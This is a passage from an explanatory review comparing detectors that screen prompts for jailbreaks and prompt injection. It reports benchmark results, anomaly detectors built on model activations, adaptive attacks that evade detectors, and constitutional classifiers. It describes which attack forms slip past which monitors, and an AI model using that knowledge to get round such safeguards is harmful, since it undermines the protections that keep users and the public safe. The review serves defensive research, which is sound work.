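| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
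| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | General model | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Product (GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught none of the plain harmful requests in nine of the 11 categories, and Prompt Guard caught none in six. Both missed every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Yet Mariaccia and colleagues report in a post about the work that some of the products flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was in a jailbreak template. Among disguised requests, LLM Guard did well against the generative attacks and one well-known narrative template, but caught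 0% of requests in some simple encodings.

The general models did better overall, but LLM Guard caught a larger share of disguised requests than Mistral Large or DeepSeek V3. NeMo, the best of the products, is itself a general model with a longer prompt, so its result is also evidence for general models. Half of the overall BELLS score comes from avoiding false positives on plain harmless prompts, and a quarter comes from each of the two detection rates. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score 0.5 out of 1, only 0.2 below LLM Guard's 0.70.

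A model that recognises a harmful request doesn't always refuse it. When Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its verdict on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures include prompts that a model called harmless and then refused, so they may overstate how often the models gave help they had judged harmful. Still, they suggest that some developers could block more harmful replies by asking the same model for a verdict first. In a pilot with 100 prompts, a vote among three models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%.

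Mariaccia and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested single messages without the replies, and they had no access to the detectors that large AI companies run internally. GPT-4, which ranked first, helped label the prompts, and this may have improved its ranking, although two human experts reviewed the borderline and harmful ones. Only 60 of the harmful disguised prompts came from generative attacks. Some products were built to detect jailbreaks, and their makers don't claim that they can judge plain requests. Mariaccia and colleagues answer that a real service has to deal with both.

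The harmless prompts, such as a question about whether the model has heard of the word "schadenfreude", were probably too easy. A commenter on the post pointed out that general models often find far-fetched harm in ordinary requests, and that such simple prompts would not reveal this problem.

### What a larger comparison changed

The general models may have done better in BELLS because they judged harm while several of the products looked for signs of an attack, or because they were much more capable. Another commenter on the post said that a study called STACK had found that prompted general models did better than specialised guards of similar size, which suggests that size was not the whole explanation.

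*BELLS-O*, the 2026 follow-up, covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including many small classifiers trained to judge content. On plain requests, the best of these classifiers matched the best general models. Qwen3Guard, a small classifier, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and took 0.72 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.19 for Qwen3Guard. Google's ShieldGemma, also trained to judge content, caught only 18.3%.

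Mariaccia and colleagues named their paper after the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The newer results weaken that interpretation, since what a detector looks for seems to matter more than how general it is.

The tests on disguised requests support this. Five dedicated jailbreak detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4% on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%.

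*BELLS-O* counts every flag on a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as an error, but a company looking for new exploits would not do so. One of the three sets of harmless prompts also consists of 836 versions of a single sentence, so the exact averages deserve little weight.

The main advantage of more capable general models was fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless wrapped requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but its detection rate was only about one percentage point higher. For one form of visual disguise, 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the prompts. *BELLS-O* doesn't test whether any model would have answered those prompts, so some of the misses may be harmless.

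Four of the five dedicated detectors caught between 89% and 98% of the jailbreaks that people had posted online, while the best general model caught 84%. This is evidence for attack-specific detectors, since many attackers copy what they find on forums. But the comparison includes no false positive rate, and some of the posts may contain only a jailbreak template, with no harmful request. When Piet and colleagues cleaned a similar collection of forum posts, they found 866 jailbreaks without a harmful request and only 72 with one. A general model might reasonably classify such a template as harmless.

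Dedicated detectors also did better on prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into a model's input to override the developer's. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. An injected instruction need not ask for anything dangerous, so a model that judges harm may miss it. *BELLS-O* asked the general models only about harm, and they might have done better with a prompt that asked about injection.

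Such rankings can be fragile. In an early run of the benchmark, a small model from Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of everything else. The research team suspected that it was recognising the style of a related Mistral model that had written some of the test prompts. After they had another model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%.

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 1.3%. A service with a million harmless exchanges could therefore get anywhere from zero to about 13,000 false alarms. When harm is rare, a test needs many more harmless prompts than this to show that a detector is usable.

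### How a detector ages

BELLS and *BELLS-O* each compare detectors at one point in time. Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to find out what happens to a trained detector as people invent new exploits. It covers February to December 2023, and its harmless prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.

Most of the jailbreaks have partly simulated dates. Piet and colleagues collected 188 archived copies of the defunct website where users voted on exploits, and estimated each exploit's daily popularity. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day, assuming that half the attackers were novices who chose exploits with many votes and half were experienced users who chose exploits gaining votes quickly. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks, and manual checks of other forum data supplied another 900.

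A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Almost all the harmful payloads were drawn at random from a single pool, so the subjects of the requests stayed much the same over the ten months while the exploits changed. The decline therefore mainly measures how quickly knowledge of exploits goes out of date. A judge of content might have declined more slowly on this dataset, but Piet and colleagues didn't test one in this way.

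Piet and colleagues addressed this by retraining the detector each week with prompts it had labelled itself. The current detector labelled the new prompts, and they added these to the training data as if the labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct human labels every week did no better. The method works when exploits change slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's attacks.

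Self-training can also go wrong. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for one that kept receiving human labels. When it retrained only monthly, it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% for a detector that never retrained. When it used only the half of the data it was least certain about, it did slightly worse than a detector that never retrained. In these cases the detector was probably training on too many of its own incorrect labels.

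The study covers single messages with human-written exploits that work for many payloads. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Almost every jailbreak in the dataset contains a harmful request, so the results can't show how often the detector would flag a harmless question in a familiar template. Such false positives were a serious weakness of this kind of detector on BELLS.

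### Testing whether an exploit works

Self-training offers little protection against attacks unlike those the detector was trained on. For these, Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring, which pairs a suspected exploit with ten other harmful requests and counts the types of harm in the replies. It runs only after a harmful reply, so it adds little overhead on ordinary traffic.

Piet and colleagues chose requests that small models refuse when stated plainly but answer when combined with a well-known jailbreak. GPT-4o-mini separated the exploit from the payload correctly about 95% of the time. It returned both a copy of the payload and a version of the prompt with the payload blanked out, so that one could make up for a mistake in the other. The researchers sent the ten test prompts to a small model, Mistral 7B, and used a moderation classifier to sort its replies by type of harm.

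At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, mostly because it doesn't flag attempts that fail. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so it was clearly better on familiar attacks.

The order reversed on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the dataset, with active monitoring outperforming the self-trained detector. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply, active monitoring caught 79% of one kind and 51% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an attack-agnostic signal carries over to new attacks. Most of active monitoring's misses came from the step that separates exploit from payload.

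The false positives occur mainly because moderation classifiers sometimes react to words such as "wound" or "abuse" in harmless text, and because Mistral sometimes answers a harmful request that contains no exploit. Using a small test model may also cause misses, since an exploit that works only on the guarded model would fail on Mistral and look harmless.

A false positive rate of 1% is high for a large service, so Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new exploits for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the detector's training data. When they combined the two methods automatically, the detection rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The gain is small because active monitoring helps most with really new attacks, and the dataset contains few of them.

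### Learning from one example

A developer can also accept that new attacks will get past a detector and concentrate on updating it quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only one example of each new attack. Its results are the best experimental evidence for defences tailored to particular attacks.

Peng and colleagues used six attack strategies, from ciphers to conversations that escalate gradually, against GPT-4o and two smaller models. Meta's content classifier Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts. For each strategy, a language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of the one known jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation, and they compared five ways of using the imitations.

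The most effective method was to train Llama Guard 2 on the imitations along with harmless prompts. This cut the success rate of the original attack strategies by 99.6%, and of variants that the developer had not seen by 93.6%. A variant might use a different cipher or hide the request in a different kind of document. Refusals of ordinary users' prompts rose only slightly. Another method, which needed less compute, had a language model write text-matching rules. These cut the success rate of the original strategies by more than 93%, but did much worse on the variants.

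When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the single examples alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time on average. Training with the full set of imitations reduced this to about 1.3%.

All the variants came from strategies that the developer had already seen, so the 93.6% is weak evidence about performance on a completely new strategy. The best method started with a classifier that already judged content, so its result shows that examples of attacks can improve such a classifier, but doesn't show that recognising attack forms is enough.

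Rapid response also needs a way to find the first example of an attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can identify harmful replies after users have received them, and they suggest rewarding people who report jailbreaks. A slow check that judges replies is attack-agnostic. The tailored defence therefore blocks repeated attacks with little computation, but it depends on a more general detector to find the first example.

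A new attack keeps working until the defence is updated. Clymer and colleagues allowed about three months for a response in their simulation, but Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough when a single reply can cause substantial harm.

### Giving a general model a list of techniques

The instructions for a general model can also describe forms of attack. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guarding the Guardrails* that this should help with conversations that escalate gradually. Each message may look harmless until near the end, so a list of harmful subjects gives little early warning. A list of techniques might help a detector notice that the user is steering the model.

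Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack an Italian language model for two hours each. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 of the successful conversations and asked it whether the user was attempting a jailbreak.

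GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 conversations it had previously missed, but missed two it had previously caught. An imbalance that large would rarely arise by chance. The biggest gain was on attempts to make the model state falsehoods, which a judge of dangerous content might not flag.

But the test included no harmless conversations, so it could not measure false positives. The taxonomy might have raised the detection rate simply by making GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. A separate test gives some reason to suspect this. When asked to name the techniques in a conversation, GPT-5 found on average only 22% of the broad families present without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

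Longer instructions don't always help, either. *BELLS-O* compared its one-line prompt with a longer one that listed types of harm. Three of four general models became less accurate with the longer prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by ten percentage points. Although the prompt listed harms rather than techniques, the result suggests that developers should test such instructions on the particular model they use and include harmless conversations in the test.

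### When each approach works better

A commenter on Mariaccia and colleagues' post argued that a jailbreak classifier's failure to catch plain harmful requests is a smaller problem if the guarded model reliably refuses them. The commenter thought such classifiers make sense against unsophisticated attackers, or alongside later monitoring and rapid response. The commenter also saw little harm in flagging a harmless request in a jailbreak template, since ordinary users don't send jailbreaks. Mariaccia and colleagues replied that fiction writers may have good reasons to use elaborate prompts, and that a proper detector should distinguish a pancake recipe from a bomb recipe inside the same story.

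Neither side gave figures for how often such prompts occur. *JailbreaksOverTime* somewhat supports the commenter, because its self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging only 0.1% of prompts from real users. A regularly retrained attack-specific detector is a good choice for a chatbot that refuses plain harmful requests and mostly faces exploits copied from the internet. It would suit a creative-writing service less well and would be a poor choice for a model that often answers plain harmful requests. A judge of content is better in those two cases, and *BELLS-O* shows that such a judge can be small and fast.

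Computing requirements used to be a stronger reason to prefer attack-specific detectors. Another comment on the post pointed out that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computation a service needs. Mariaccia and colleagues suggested using a smaller model as the monitor, which they guessed would add about 10%, but they had not tried it. Small content classifiers now make the difference in computation less important.

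Detectors that judge content or behaviour have an advantage against new exploits, but how much judging content helps depends on the type of harm. Across 24 systems in *BELLS-O*, the average detection rate for plain requests was 90.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 74.4% for harmful manipulation. This fits the theoretical expectation that content is easier to judge when people can clearly define the harm. A low detection rate can also reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. On BELLS, GPT-4 flagged only 30% of the requests for expert advice that the benchmark treated as harmful, perhaps because OpenAI's policy allowed the rest.

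A company can use both kinds of detector, but if an attack-specific detector is the first stage of a cascade, the plain requests and new exploits that it misses never reach the judge of content. Running the two side by side and acting on a flag from either avoids this problem but produces more false positives.

The case for judging content is strongest when one or two answers could do serious harm. Rapid response and self-training both need earlier examples of similar attacks. Active monitoring doesn't, but it starts only after the model has written a harmful reply, and it then needs time for ten more. Of the detectors in these experiments, only a content judge has a good chance of stopping a new exploit the first time someone uses it.

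## Experiments with detectors that were shown no attacks

An anomaly detector fitted only to normal inputs might stop a new exploit the first time someone uses it, as a judge of content could. Several recent detectors are also fitted to plainly worded harmful requests, which are easy to collect, but their designers hold back the jailbreaks until the test. A good result in such a test is fairly direct evidence that a detector doesn't depend on the form of the attack.

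Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over every threshold, including those that would flag half of all harmless inputs, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at any threshold a company would accept.

### Measuring distance from normal

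An anomaly detector for a language model often starts with the activations at one layer, which form a list of numbers *h*. Its designers compute the average list μ over many normal inputs and then measure how far a new input lies from it. Ordinary distance is a poor measure here, because some of the numbers vary a lot from one normal input to the next and others hardly vary at all. The Mahalanobis distance *D* allows for this:

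*D*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies among normal inputs and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal inputs vary little.

Suppose there are only two numbers, with μ = 0 and Σ = diag(4, 1), so their variances are 4 and 1. The point (4, 1) then has *D*² = 16/4 + 1/1 = 5, and the point (1, 3) has *D*² = 1/4 + 9/1 = 9.25. The point (1, 3) is nearer to the average in ordinary distance (3.2 compared with 4.1), but it is more unusual. If normal inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, only 1% have a *D*² above 9.21. A detector with that threshold flags (1, 3) and passes (4, 1).

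The formula does not measure harm. The threshold is set to flag 1% of normal inputs, and it catches an attack only if the attack lies where normal inputs are rare.

Real activations also have far more than two dimensions. A model with 7 billion parameters typically produces about 4,096 numbers per layer, and a covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred such activations has no inverse. Designers therefore have to simplify the activations first, and their method largely determines what the detector finds.

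### Reconstruction error

Liang, Xu and colleagues built Learning to Detect, a detector for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They describe it in two 2025 papers, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* and *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. Both papers test the same detector, so they aren't independent evidence.

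For each layer of the model, Liang and colleagues train a simple classifier on 100 harmless inputs and 100 plainly harmful ones. Each classifier gives a probability that the input is harmful, which reduces thousands of activations to a short list of probabilities, one per layer. They then train an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses a list and rebuilds it, on the lists from 320 harmless inputs. It rebuilds similar lists accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists serves as the anomaly score.

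The test models were LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, with about 7 billion parameters each, and CogVLM, with about 17 billion. One paper reserved five attacks for testing and the other reserved six. Some of these attacks disguised the request in text or pictures, and others made small computed changes to an image.

The results depended heavily on the choice of harmless test inputs. One set of results used 400 questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark, and another used 400 from MM-Vet2, whose tasks combine several skills.

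| Model | AUROC, SEED-Bench | Caught at 1% false positives, SEED-Bench | AUROC, MM-Vet2 | Caught at 1% false positives, MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.982 | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.984 | 76.4% |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 100% | 0.971 | 71.7% |

The extra attack in the MM-Vet2 columns doesn't explain the drop. For an attack that splits the request between image and text, switching the harmless questions from SEED-Bench to MM-Vet2 cut the detection rate at 1% false positives from 100% to 0% on all three models, although AUROC was still between 0.88 and 0.96. On LLaVA, every instance of this attack scored between 0.44 and 0.54. No harmless SEED-Bench question scored above 0.24, so a threshold could separate them perfectly from the attack. Harmless MM-Vet2 questions scored as high as 0.75, and enough of them scored above the attack that no threshold with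 1% false positives could detect it.

Setting a threshold in advance is hard for the same reason. In both papers, Liang and colleagues chose a threshold that would flag 10% of a separate harmless set. For LLaVA, this gave a threshold of 0.075 with one harmless set and 0.253 with another. The average MM-Vet2 question scored 0.107, so a company using the lower threshold would have flagged a large share of these questions.

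Liang and colleagues also scored harmless university-level questions on art, computer science and mathematics. The average scores were close to those for MM-Vet2 and well below those for the attacks, which suggests that unfamiliar subjects alone don't raise the score much. But a low average doesn't rule out the rare high scores that cause false alarms. One harmless request for code to redraw a figure scored higher than a jailbreak. Liang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

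### Following a prompt through the layers

The way a model's activations change as it processes a prompt may help identify jailbreaks. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a jailbreak's activations should resemble those of a harmful request in some layers, because it contains one, and those of a harmless request in others, because the model goes on to answer it. An ordinary question's activations should resemble those of other harmless questions in every layer.

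The MTK detector compares each new prompt with 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, nearest first, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest prompts of any kind are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If 20 harmful prompts come first and ten harmless ones follow, it is 25.5. The averages from all layers form a sequence, which is scored by an anomaly detector fitted only to sequences from harmless prompts. Using ranks instead of raw distances makes layers easier to compare because the scale of the activations no longer matters.

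Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten kinds of attack that it had not been shown. The attacks ranged from prompts people had posted online to automated searches and translation into a rare language. Each test contained 500 jailbreaks and 500 harmless prompts. MTK's average AUROC was 0.94, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack.

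They also tested harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as questions that mention crime or weapons. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks from one automated search and flagged only 2% of the alarming prompts. SelfDefend, which had GPT-3.5 judge each prompt, caught 99% of the jailbreaks but flagged 55% of the alarming prompts, so detectors that judge content can also raise false alarms on harmless prompts.

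Two choices made this test easier for MTK. A quarter of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from the benchmark that supplied the alarming test prompts, and Zhang and colleagues used only prompts that the guarded model had not refused. They argue that a detector based on a model's activations can hardly treat a prompt as harmless when the model itself treats it as harmful. But excluding the refused prompts also removed those most likely to cause false alarms. When they gave other detectors similar prompts to learn from, false alarms usually fell, but so did the detection rate, in one case from 73% to 41%.

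MTK's accuracy also depends on its reference prompts. Across nine other combinations of sources for the harmless and harmful prompts, its AUROC on one model averaged 0.88.

### Relying on one early layer

In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) use only the model's fourth layer, so their detector could stop a request before the model has done most of its computation. They trained it on harmless and plainly harmful prompts and tested it on Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, again with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The held-out attacks were two automated searches and one method that disguises requests as programming tasks.

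Within each layer, these models compute two lists of numbers and multiply them entry by entry. If an entry in one list responds strongly to a harmful subject but the matching entry in the other is near zero, their product is near zero and the signal is lost. ALERT therefore trains a classifier on each list before the multiplication and averages the two results. On Llama 3, this step raised accuracy against one automated attack from 49%, no better than guessing, to 94%.

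ALERT then gives less weight to tokens whose activations lie far from the averages for its training prompts. This is almost the reverse of anomaly detection, because Lin and colleagues treat the strange parts of a jailbreak as noise that hides the harmful request, and they reduce that noise to judge the request.

Average accuracy was 96% on Llama 3, 94% on Mistral and 90% on Vicuna. The harmless test prompts were difficult because GPT-5 wrote them by changing the aim of each harmful request while keeping its structure and tone. Lin and colleagues did not test harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, the other obvious source of false alarms.

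ALERT's training data contained no jailbreaks, but Lin and colleagues had examined some while designing it. They compared layers using one of the three attacks that they later tested it on. Their choice of layers may also not suit other methods. Lin and colleagues found the clearest differences in the third and fourth layers, whereas MTK worked better with the later half of the layers than the earlier half, and best with all of them.

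### Separating the goal from the framing

Many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and change only how the user presents it. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, describe this with a simple model of refusal. Suppose the language model weighs several considerations, and *r* − *b* lists the reward minus the penalty of doing the task under each one. The framing *F* sets the weights ω(*F*), and the model complies if

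Π = ω(*F*)ᵀ(*r* − *b*)

exceeds a threshold. To take an invented example, let a task score +3 for helpfulness and −5 for safety, with a threshold of 0. With equal weights of 0.5, Π = −1 and the model refuses. If a new framing changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, Π = 1.4 and the model complies, although the task is the same.

Farzam and colleagues train a small network to split a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The network learns from pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing, but not both. Training makes the lists for the shared part more similar, discourages overlap between the goal and framing lists, and requires that the original activations can be rebuilt from the two lists. It deliberately allows some overlap, because not every framing makes sense with every goal. An anomaly detector called FrameShield then examines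 only the framing list.

Farzam and colleagues report that FrameShield improved detection across several families of models. They built its training pairs from a starting set that included jailbreaks, so it fits the description "shown no attacks" only loosely, and its results are weaker evidence about entirely new attacks than MTK's. A detector that examines only the framing should also give similar scores to a harmful question and a harmless one in the same jailbreak template. Whether flagging the harmless one is an error depends on the company's policy.

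### Altering the prompt and comparing the replies

Some jailbreaks depend on exact wording or on precise changes to an image, so a small alteration may make the model refuse. An ordinary question should get much the same answer when altered in the same way. An earlier detector, JailGuard, uses this difference. It makes several altered versions of an input, for example by translating the text or blurring the image, sends each to the model and measures how much the replies differ. JailGuard needs no access to the model's activations, so a company could use it with a model rented from someone else.

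JailGuard did poorly in comparisons by the designers of competing detectors. Liang and colleagues tested it on three vision-language models. Its average AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.74 with SEED-Bench questions as the harmless set, and between 0.48 and 0.59 with MM-Vet2, which is little better than guessing. A likely reason is that answers to complex questions about a picture also change when someone blurs or rotates it. Zhang and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.55 on a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and 0.81 on Qwen-VL. In a separate test, JailGuard flagged 45% of harmless but alarming text-image pairs on LLaVA and 24% on Qwen-VL.

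These researchers had an interest in showing that their own detectors were better, and JailGuard might have done better with settings chosen for each test. The difference in speed is harder to dispute. With eight altered versions per input, JailGuard took 15 to 21 seconds, compared with 0.25 to 0.62 seconds for Learning to Detect.

SmoothLLM applies a similar idea to text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it made ten altered copies of each prompt and took a majority vote on the results. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.81 across the four language models, and its AUROC for individual attacks ranged from 0.18 to 0.98. Such wide variation would be expected if small changes to the text break some jailbreaks but not others. Altering a few characters may affect a jailbreak in ordinary, persuasive prose no more than it affects a harmless question.

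Whether such methods are free of attack examples is also debatable. Liang and colleagues class JailGuard as a method that needs no training, while Zhang and colleagues list it among those that use jailbreak data. Lin and colleagues point out that a method that scores prompts without training can still need a threshold, which users often set from the scores of known jailbreaks.

### Unusual inputs and harmful inputs

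An anomaly score measures how rare an input would be among harmless ones. A company wants to know how likely the input is to be harmful, which also depends on how common similar inputs are among harmful ones and how common harmful inputs are overall. Code in an obscure programming language is rare among harmless prompts, but if it is equally rare among harmful ones, its rarity is no evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues expect some false alarms of this kind from MTK and mention sarcasm and role-play as likely causes.

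A detector fitted only to normal inputs may miss plainly worded harmful requests. A short, fluent question about poisoning someone has the same grammar and length as one about cooking for someone. The detector will flag the question about poisoning only if its subject changes the measurement enough to stand out from the other variation among inputs.

When Liang and colleagues removed the layer-by-layer classifiers and fitted the autoencoder directly to the raw activations, average AUROC on the three models fell to between 0.15 and 0.48. A score below 0.5 means that attacks generally looked more normal to the detector than the harmless test questions did. Much of the successful version's accuracy therefore comes from the 100 plainly harmful examples, which direct it towards differences between harmful and harmless requests.

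MTK and ALERT also depend on harmful prompts. MTK's positions depend on 800 harmful reference prompts, and ALERT is an ordinary classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts. These detectors partly classify content, using activations instead of text. They need some definition of harm, but they don't need examples of jailbreaks, which is more important. Their tests counted jailbreaks as the positive cases, so the published detection rates don't cover plain harmful requests.

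### Balanced tests and real traffic

Zhang and colleagues report MTK's detection rate for one kind of automated attack at several false positive rates, using equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The last column below applies the same rates to traffic in which 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier worked example.

| False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | Precision on the balanced test | Precision with 1 harmful exchange in 10,000 |
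|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 99% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 74% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 93% | 94% | 0.2% |

At the 5% setting, a service with a million exchanges would get about 50,000 false alarms and 93 correct alarms. Learning to Detect would have the same problem, despite its near-perfect scores on SEED-Bench. Even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of only about 1% at a false positive rate of 1%.

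Like *BELLS-O*, these tests contain too few harmless prompts. With 500 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to half a prompt, so the first row of the table describes a threshold set at or near the score of the highest-scoring harmless prompt. One different prompt could have changed the result considerably.

ALERT's tests were smaller still. Lin and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision with the detection rate, but no false positive rates. For Llama 3 on one of their three benchmarks, accuracy was 96.2% and F1 was 96.4%. These figures are consistent with a test in which ALERT caught all 40 jailbreaks and flagged 3 of 39 harmless prompts. The false positive rate would then be nearly 8%, or about 77,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges. With only 39 harmless prompts, though, the true rate could be much lower or higher.

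Such rates rule out using these detectors alone to block users, but they would be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues let their first detector send about 10% of traffic to the next stage, and MTK caught 95% of the attacks in the table at a false positive rate of 10%. Detectors that use activations also suit this role because they add little computation.

All these results come from fairly small open models. The designers have to refit their detectors for each new model, and good separation at 7 billion parameters doesn't guarantee the same in the much larger models most people use.

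### Attackers who knew the detector

Holding back attacks shows whether a detector works on methods it wasn't trained on, but not how it handles an attack designed against it. Liang and colleagues did not test such an attack, which they list as a limitation. Lin and colleagues did not test one either. One of their three attacks is called "Adaptive Attack", but it is a fixed method that is not adapted to ALERT.

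Zhang and colleagues ran such a test, giving the attacker full access to the guarded model and the detector. Four older detectors that rely on activations or gradients caught none of the attacks on Vicuna and between 0% and 28% on Llama 2. MTK caught 85% on Vicuna and 76% on Llama 2. With MTK, 13% of attempts on Vicuna and 17% on Llama 2 both got a harmful answer and escaped detection, compared with averages of 88% and 60% for the other four.

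This is good evidence that MTK is harder to defeat than those detectors, but weaker evidence that it is hard to defeat in absolute terms, because its designers also designed the attacks on it. An attacker can't optimise directly against MTK's score, so the designers used three approximations of it, all with the same underlying search method. Tramèr's survey of image detectors suggests that outsiders with more time would do better, and Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may succeed.

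A 17% success rate also understates the risk from an attacker who has private copies of the model and the detector, because they can test many prompts offline and send only those that work. An attacker could realistically have both when a company runs a publicly available model behind a published detector. An attacker without these copies has to experiment on the live service, where each failed attempt may be flagged.

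## Classifiers that read the whole exchange, tested by paid attackers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to try to break its detectors, a more severe test than MTK's designers gave theirs. It calls them constitutional classifiers, after the written rules used to produce their training data. Its researchers described the first generation in January 2025 and the second in January 2026. Both classify content, and their rules cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

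### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues published the rules for one version, which covered only chemical weapons. The harmful list includes obtaining, making and delivering the most strictly controlled chemicals, as well as getting around export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless list is much longer and includes everyday chemistry as well as many crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting. Those crimes count as harmless because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons, and the model's own refusal training has to deal with the rest.

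Training examples based on the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40%. A likely reason is that a classifier not trained on harmless questions near the boundary flags too many of them. Its owner then has to raise the threshold, so the classifier misses more attacks.

The researchers turned the lists into training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes requests for the categories on both lists, and then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
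2. Another model removes the cases in which the helpful-only model refused after all.
3. The researchers make disguised copies by translating or paraphrasing the examples or putting them into known jailbreak formats, sometimes several of these at once. Each copy keeps its original label.
4. They add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

The researchers disguised harmless training examples as well as harmful ones, so a jailbreak template alone is not evidence of harm. Some of the products in BELLS seemed to treat it as evidence when they flagged a recipe for hot chocolate. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when their training data contained more kinds of disguise.

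The researchers made one exception to judging by content. They trained the prompt classifier to block any attempt to teach the model a code, whatever the coded text contains, because no classifier can judge text it can't read. This rule targets a form of attack, so it makes the design partly attack-specific.

### Two classifiers and an interrupted reply

The first generation used two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for this task. One classified the prompt before the model answered. The other received only the reply and classified it while the model was still writing.

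Judging an unfinished reply is hard because the training labels describe complete replies, and a dangerous reply can begin with harmless sentences. After each token *t*, the classifier computes a score *z*ₜ, which the function σ converts into a probability between 0 and 1. The system can't resume a reply after stopping it, so in use the outcome depends on the highest probability so far. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the probabilities after four tokens would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The system stops at the third token, even though the probability would have fallen below the threshold at the fourth.

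Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended it with the ordinary probability:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) σ(*z*ₜ) + ω max σ(*z*ₛ), taken over all tokens *s* ≤ *t*

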